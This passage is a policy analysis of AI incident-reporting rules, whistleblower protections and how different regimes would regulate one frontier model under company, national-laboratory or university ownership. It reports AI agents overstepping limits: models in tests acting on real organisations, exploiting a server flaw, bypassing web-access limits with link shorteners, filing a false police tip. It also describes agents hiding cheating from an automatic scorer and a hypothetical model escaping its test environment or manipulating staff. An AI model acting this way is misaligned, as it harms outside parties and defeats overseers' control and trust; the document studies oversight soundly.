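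Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had an accident while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its own account on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default. Anthropic needed information about the incident to study its model, and other testers needed it to check their settings.

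### Deadlines and triggers

Existing rules differ both in how fast a developer must report and in what counts as an incident.

| Rule | Main triggers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model against its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
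| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Broadly the same as California | 72 hours |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |

The EU code's deadlines are for a first report. Developers then send updates, followed by a final report once they have resolved the incident, so they don't have to understand the cause before warning anyone. For high-risk AI *systems*, the AI Act sets separate deadlines, also between 2 and 15 days, which will matter in practice once the postponed high-risk rules start.

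The event that triggers a reporting duty can matter more than the deadline. Suppose a foreign spy copies a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt. California's SB 53 requires a report of such a theft only if it causes death or injury, so the company might have nothing to report. In Europe, a company following the code would have five days to report it. A US federal laboratory would have to report the breach much sooner under ordinary cybersecurity rules. The public developer would therefore face the stricter duty, even though no AI law applies to it.

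California's deception trigger is also difficult to apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer. It is debatable whether that was serious enough to qualify, and OpenAI would make the initial decision.

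### Hacked agencies and hacked companies

For now, US cybersecurity law sets stricter incident-reporting rules for government than for companies. A federal civilian agency must tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within an hour after its security team identifies a possible compromise of its systems, and must notify Congress of a major incident within seven days. National security systems have separate reporting channels.

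Congress passed a law in 2022 to make companies that run critical infrastructure report too, but the duty has not started. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing them. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once the rule takes effect, companies will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, so it is uncertain which AI developers the final rule will cover. Under existing rules, listed companies generally have four business days to tell investors about a cyber incident once they decide it is material, and many defence contractors have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon.

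This gap has more to do with how governments make rules than with any difference in danger. A stolen password can do as much damage at a private power company as at a federal one. But the White House can instruct its own agencies, while a new duty on companies needs a statute, a public consultation and often years of lobbying.

These rules also have a weakness when applied to AI, because they generally require the *victim* to report. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the attack started on OpenAI's side, and most of the explanation was in OpenAI's logs. An AI incident law has to cover both the developer whose model caused the harm and the organisation that suffered it.

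### The Energy Department's occurrence reports

The Department of Energy already runs a reporting system broad enough to serve as a model. Its order on occurrence reporting applies to laboratories and other sites, including those run by contractors. When something goes wrong, the facility's manager decides how serious it is, generally within two hours of discovery. The site notifies the department, files a written report within days and, for more serious events, investigates the causes and lists corrections. The reports go into a central database so that other sites can learn from them.

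The order covers injuries, fires, releases of radioactive material and failures of safety equipment. It also covers some near misses, in which at most one safeguard prevented a reportable accident, and lets managers report any other event that worries them. If an AI agent running an experiment sent a command to open a valve too far, and a mechanical stop prevented a toxic leak, SB 53 would not require a company to report it, because nobody died or was hurt. A laboratory might well have to report it as a near miss.

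The system would still need changes to work for AI. Its categories mainly concern physical hazards, so reporting a dangerous ability found in testing would be left to a manager's discretion. The manager also works for a contractor whose fee may fall if the site looks unsafe, and the department receives reports about its own programmes. Better triggers for reporting would include an agent leaving its test environment, the theft of weights, and a model unexpectedly reaching a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI and Argonne could have the same triggers, but their reports might go to different places because Argonne's could contain classified details.

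### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, three days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled out a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com suggesting that it might know something about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

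They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it probably did little harm. If the spam filter had missed it, detectives could have spent weeks pursuing it and might have contacted the victim's family. The delay would have been seriously harmful, because an investigator who doesn't know that software wrote a tip has no reason to drop it.

The tip was one of several cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, also describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic rated the impact as minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies.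 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An earlier warning could have led other developers to restrict their own agents sooner.

None of the AI incident rules in the table would clearly have required Anthropic to report the tip. No one was injured, and a false web form is far from a catastrophic risk. A shorter deadline would not necessarily have helped, because deadlines usually run from discovery. If a developer takes 70 days to notice what its model did, it has until day 73 to report under New York's rule and until day 85 under California's. Developers should therefore also have a duty to keep records of what their agents do on real systems and to search those records regularly, so that they discover incidents sooner.

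The rules would probably have been only slightly stricter if a national laboratory's agent had sent the tip. The occurrence order might have applied if a manager considered the event important enough. The laboratory might also have treated the event as misuse of a government computer, and it would have had a stronger case for reporting if the agent had broken into a server. If the laboratory was using the agent in its ordinary civilian work and had classed that use as high-impact, M-25-21 would have required it to monitor for adverse effects. I know of no general AI rule that would have set a deadline for the laboratory to call the Philadelphia police.

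EU data protection law is a better example to follow. Since 2018 it has given companies and most public bodies the same 72-hour deadline for telling a regulator about a breach of personal data, and both must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A similar AI rule could require any developer to warn an outside organisation soon after discovering that a model had entered that organisation's systems or sent it false information.

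### Who can raise the alarm

Reporting duties need to come with protection for staff who bypass their manager, because a manager who decides not to report an incident may be the only person authorized to report it. That protection currently depends on who employs the staff.

SB 53 protects company employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a concern about catastrophic risk or a breach of the act to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer with a different job, or a tester at an outside firm, has to rely on other laws. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, and it expressly includes staff of the state and the University of California. That statute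 is less useful to someone worried about a danger that is legal. New York's general whistleblower law covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but public employees there come under a separate statute.

Employees of federal contractors, including contractors that run the national laboratories, have broader protection in some ways. They can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general, a member of Congress or the official overseeing the contract, even if nobody has broken a law. An Argonne employee could therefore warn about a dangerous chemistry model without showing that it met California's definition of catastrophic risk. Most federal civilian employees have similar rights.

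People who work with classified models have fewer options, since giving secrets to a journalist can be a crime. Intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. On the advice of government lawyers, the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees until after the inspector general had told them it existed.

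The law forbids agencies to retaliate against such staff, including by revoking their security clearances. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employment appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have generally declined to review them too. An engineer who loses a clearance usually loses the job as well. An OpenAI safety researcher who suffers retaliation can sue in a California court, while a cleared colleague in an intelligence agency mostly has to appeal to officials in the executive branch.

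Secrecy justifies sending the two researchers' warnings to different people, but not protecting the government researcher less. Congress could let cleared staff take AI safety concerns to the intelligence committees without waiting for an agency head to forward them. It could also let an independent panel restore a clearance that an agency revoked in retaliation.

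## How would each regime treat the same frontier model in different hands?

Whistleblower protection is only one of the rules that depend on who employs the people building a model. Comparing the same model under different owners is the easiest way to see how much the rules vary.

Suppose the model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, which is three times the threshold in California and New York and 30 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In tests, it finds unknown flaws in the software that controls power grids and writes working code to exploit them. It could have any of three developers:

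- a company with revenues of $20 billion a year, which sells access to the model worldwide;
- a national laboratory, which uses the model for federal research and is run for the Department of Energy by a limited liability company that a private university controls;
- a consortium of private and state universities, which has set up a joint non-profit body to train the model and plans to publish the weights.

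### The model under present law

| | Company | National laboratory | University consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | All the duties of a large frontier developer | Probably none while it does federal work. *Unsettled:* whether its contractor would count as a large developer if the act applied | Basic report and incident reports. *Unsettled:* whose revenue counts, and the position of state universities |
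| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same, plus a statement of its owners and a share of the regulator's costs | Probably none, for the same reason | *Unsettled:* whether the exemption for universities' academic research extends to a joint body |
| US federal policy | Voluntary cyber tests before release, which are hard to refuse | M-25-21 for high-impact civilian uses, NSPM-11 for national security, and contract rules on breaches and accidents. *Unsettled:* whether the cyber tests apply | Conditions attached to any grants. *Unsettled:* whether the cyber tests exempt open models |
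| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties, because it supplies the model in the EU | None while the model stays in the laboratory. *Unsettled:* the effect of sharing it with European partners | Systemic-risk duties once it publishes the weights |

New York exempts the Empire AI consortium by name, which suggests that its legislature didn't expect the academic exemption to cover a joint body automatically. The federal tests are hard to assess because the government hasn't published its standards. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration how it judges a model's risk to national security (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

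The White House has since asked more of companies, though not by law. On 29 September it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). All six are companies, so the accord wouldn't bring an auditor into the laboratory or the consortium.

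The California row may soon change too. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards, whereas SB 53 currently lets each company write its own.

### Whose revenue counts?

California's SB 53 imposes much heavier duties on a developer once its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, passes $500 million. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The company is far above the threshold with or without its affiliates, but it is harder to determine whether the laboratory's contractor exceeds it.

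Suppose the Energy Department pays $1.2 billion a year to run the laboratory and pays the contractor a fee of $6 million. The contractor is a large developer if the money for wages and electricity counts as its gross revenue, but it falls far below the threshold if only the fee counts.

The owner's revenue may be enough even if the department's payments don't count. The University of Chicago controls UChicago Argonne LLC and takes in billions of dollars a year, so Argonne's contractor would probably be a large developer without those payments. At Lawrence Livermore, the University of California, Bechtel and other partners share ownership of the contractor, and a court would have to read their agreement to find out whether any of them controls it. An affiliate must also be a "person". If the University of California isn't one under SB 53, its revenue might not count even if it controlled the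 contractor.

No court has had to decide any of this, and the Supreme Court's rule against states directly regulating federal facilities may mean none will. But Congress could allow such regulation, as it did for hazardous waste fines. The affiliates test would then determine whether the laboratory had to publish a safety framework and send California summaries of its internal risks, or only report incidents and describe any model it released.

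The consortium could use the same test to its advantage. If its leading private university trained the model, that university's tuition and hospital revenue would count. A joint non-profit with $300 million in grants and six equal members, none of which controls it, would stay below the revenue threshold, even if the same researchers did the same work.

### What each regime would cover

This table compares how the regimes treat four possible harms. "Yes" means that someone has a legal duty to look for the harm or report it, but does not guarantee that they will prevent it.

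| Harm | Government-stricter | Company-stricter | Equal-duty | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses the company's model to attack a power grid | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spies copy the weights from the laboratory | Only if the rules cover training | No | Yes | Yes |
| A benefits office uses the model and wrongly refuses thousands of claims | Yes | No | Only if the rules also cover deployers | Yes |
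| A security agency uses the model to hack journalists' phones | Only without a national security exemption | No | Only if the rules cover deployers and have no such exemption | Only without such an exemption |

A *government-stricter regime* like Canada's works best for the benefits office, which has to assess the system whoever built the model. It does nothing about the company's sales to criminals. Legislators could extend it to training, but then the laboratory would have to protect its weights to a legal standard and the company, which holds the same weights, would not, so spies would have reason to target the company instead.

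An agency could escape the training rules by closing its own project and buying the model. It could also avoid the rules on use by buying only the results, for example by paying a contractor to run the model and send it a list of suspicious claims. US agencies have done something similar with phone data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. Agencies including Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought location data from commercial brokers without warrants.

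Under a *company-stricter regime*, work would instead move from the company to the laboratory. The company could ask the laboratory to train the model on Argonne's planned Solstice machine, which could finish in about five weeks, and then take a copy. It could fine-tune that copy with another 10^25 operations, sell it worldwide and argue that it was not a frontier developer, since SB 53 counts only a developer's own computing power. A court might well decide that the company was responsible for the whole run. The company would also have to share control of its most valuable product with the government, so it would probably take this route only if the duties were very burdensome.

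The federal bills would leave part of this gap open. The July version of *The Frontier Act*, from Representative Trahan's office, counts what a developer pays "in interstate or foreign commerce" for training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A laboratory's chip purchases would probably count, but the bill's revenue test could still exclude the laboratory. If the company in this example spent at least $10 billion on development, it would have to hire a licensed independent verifier. Trahan's office puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost the company $30 million, or 0.15% of its annual revenue.

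*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and that two stronger ones have appeared. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. All three bills would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws.

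Under an *equal-duty regime*, a developer gains nothing by moving work between sectors, because the same rules apply in both. Partners could still avoid the rules by dividing the work. If the company, the laboratory and the consortium each did a third of the training in turn, each would use exactly 10^26 operations, and the American threshold is more than 10^26. Under a law that counted operations as SB 53 does, the result would be a frontier model with no frontier developer. Counting all the training a model has received, whoever did it, would solve this but might also cover a small firm that made a minor change. The EU's one-third rule is a reasonable compromise. The laboratory would double the computing power already spent on the model and the consortium would add another half, so both would exceed one third and become providers.

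An equal duty need not be a large burden for a public developer, because others have already done much of the work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the same four measures, including a safety framework, recur in American and international rules. METR (2025) has written an example framework that draws on the EU code and SB 53, and anyone may copy it. METR warns that the example doesn't reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a public laboratory would still have to choose its own tests and limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which would also make sense in a public laboratory.

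A *layered regime* keeps this common minimum and adds an assessment when somebody uses the model to exercise public power. It would cover the contractor with the list of suspicious claims if the law treated the list as part of the agency's decision, so agencies would have a reason to call such lists mere advice. Agencies might also move a project onto a classified network. If the common minimum had the usual national security exemption, neither layer would then apply to the laboratory's copy of the model. The regime would do little about a chief executive who used the model to gain political influence, because that is not an exercise of public power.

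### Apertus and the EU's rules

A public developer in Europe has already documented its model under rules written for both sectors. When the Swiss universities released Apertus in September 2025, they posted the public summary of training data that the AI Act requires beside the weights, along with a description of how they followed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Switzerland isn't in the EU, but the Act applies to foreign providers that put their models on the EU market.

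The developers also addressed issues that companies often leave vague. They removed web pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, including copies collected before the owners objected. They provide an address for requests to delete personal data and a filter that blocks such data in the model's output, and they advise users to download a new version of the filter every six months.

Apertus is good evidence that public developers can produce ordinary documentation. It is weaker evidence about this example, because the new model would take nearly 50 times as much computing power to train and would bring duties on dangerous capabilities and serious incidents that the Swiss developers never had to meet. A foreign consortium above the threshold would also need an authorised representative in the EU, which the Act does not require for open models below it.

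Openness itself would be a problem. If the consortium published weights that could help someone attack a power grid, it couldn't recall them after the first attack or stop users from removing the safeguards. Tan and colleagues, who want much more public investment in AI, accept that open models are often less safe than closed ones. They point out that testing and monitoring need steady funding, which volunteers and poorly funded organisations can't provide. Research grants usually end after a few years, but people may use a published model for much longer, so even a consortium with excellent documents could have nobody left to read the incident reports.

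### Safety features for a government project

The laboratory is less likely to publish its weights, but outsiders would also see much less of what it does. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes internal rules for such a case. She imagines that the US government has taken direct control of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all intellectual work. She takes no position on whether it should. Based partly on interviews with experts, she recommends seven safety features:

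1. reporting requirements and protected channels for warnings;
2. procedures for pausing development;
3. a board with binding authority;
4. internal audit and a separate team to monitor risk;
5. a division to follow foreign rivals and prepare for diplomatic crises;
6. a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements on AI;
7. limits on using AI to automate the research.

The first four would suit a national laboratory even without a nationalised industry.

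Technical staff would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. They would also report each time "effective compute", the computing power adjusted for better training methods, grew by a set factor. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two for its own tests, Anthropic's used four, and Google DeepMind's used six. If the laboratory's last tested model used 10^25 operations and its methods haven't improved, growth to 3 × 10^26 would trigger four reports with a factor of two, two with a factor of four, and one with a factor of six.

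Hastings-Woodhouse wants reporting to start well before work must stop. For example, the laboratory might have to report a model that could find flaws in grid software, and pause if the model could also exploit them. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a channel is compatible with secrecy because warnings can be fast without being public, but speed is of little use if the president doesn't want to act on them.

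Staff could also dissent formally and stay anonymous by having a surrogate present their case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission resolves technical disagreements with three-person panels, ideally drawn from outside the dissenter's chain of command. In a small classified team, though, colleagues might easily guess who raised the concern.

If an engineer sees the half-trained model trying to leave its test environment, she can ask a designated colleague to stop the run, however junior she is, and the colleague must do so. That colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the pause in writing within an hour, and longer pauses need approval from more senior people. If nobody below the board can settle the matter, the board decides whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

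A saboteur could use this power to delay the project, but an hour-long false alarm would add only about 0.1% to a five-week run. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a more cautious version, in which staff request a pause and the audit or risk team quickly reviews the request.

Planned pauses would be harder to defend politically. The technical team would have to present a "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe) before training, after the main training stage, before internal use and before giving a model new permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses to be necessary. A government that believed China was about to overtake it would be tempted to drop the requirement. Congress could also grant an exemption, as it did for the Tellico Dam.

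A **binding board** of civilian experts would vote on whether the project could train a larger model or use one internally, with a supermajority required for decisions that might be irreversible. Congress would give the board its powers by statute, and the president and the Senate would choose its members, much as they do for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The new board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the two overlap.

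Vacancies have weakened the nuclear board, so the new board's voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose Congress created five seats and required four votes to approve a training run. With two seats empty, the board could approve nothing, and a president who wanted quick approval would have to fill at least one. If the law instead let the project continue whenever the board lacked a quorum, the president could remove the check by leaving seats vacant.

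Even a full board might not be independent. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. Board members would also need security clearances, which the executive branch grants, so a president who couldn't overrule an expert's vote might still be able to exclude the expert from deliberations.

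An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the safeguards worked. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse separates the risk team from the managers because people who want a project to continue may produce a lower estimate, even unconsciously. Experts disagree enormously about these probabilities. If one method put the model's chance of causing a disaster at 0.1% and another put it at 5%, leaders under pressure could choose the method they preferred.

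She suggests that a special inspector general could do the auditing, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. That office published many embarrassing findings over more than a decade, but in 2017 the US military classified figures on Afghan forces that the office had previously published. An auditor of a secret AI project could face the same problem, and would need a way to give Congress the information it could no longer publish.

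### Hazard levels and resident examiners

Hastings-Woodhouse's design would not apply to companies or universities. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of danger that could apply to all three developers. The Washington Sun, a news outlet, hosts the November document, which has no named author. Its appeals to courage and the American people suggest that a politician's office wrote it, but that is only a guess.

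The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. They would consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, test the levels against real incidents, and publish them within six months. The idea comes from biosafety levels and the Energy Department's categories for nuclear sites. A nuclear facility is in the top category if an accident could seriously affect people beyond the site, and in the lowest of the three if the effects would be purely local.

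The model in this example would presumably get a high cyber rating, and ownership would be no reason to change it. Hazard levels would improve on the present computing thresholds if the tests behind them were good. However, the Energy Department's laboratories would help write a scale that might apply to their own models, which would give them some interest in making it lenient.

Independent federal examiners would also work inside the companies that develop the most advanced AI, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while the company was still building the model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at power plants and limits how long they can stay at one site, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. AI examiners would need similar limits, and salaries high enough to make a job at the company less tempting.

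The proposal covers government developers only in part. The hazard scale could apply to them, but the proposal places the examiners at *companies*. A laboratory's contractor is technically a company, though the word was almost certainly meant for businesses like OpenAI. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use, and on a natural reading this includes models that agencies build themselves. The duty to disclose known risks and incidents applies to defence contractors, and the penalties for hiding serious risks apply to companies. Neither would apply if an agency's own staff hid the same test result.

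Congress could extend the law to public developers by adding one sentence, but examiners would need extra powers to inspect them. At Livermore, examiners would need clearances from the Energy Department, which runs the programme they would be examining, so the law should set a deadline for granting them. They would also need authority to stop a training run that the energy secretary wanted to continue. At the university consortium, they would need fewer clearances but would have to start earlier, because they could do very little about a dangerous model after the consortium published its weights.
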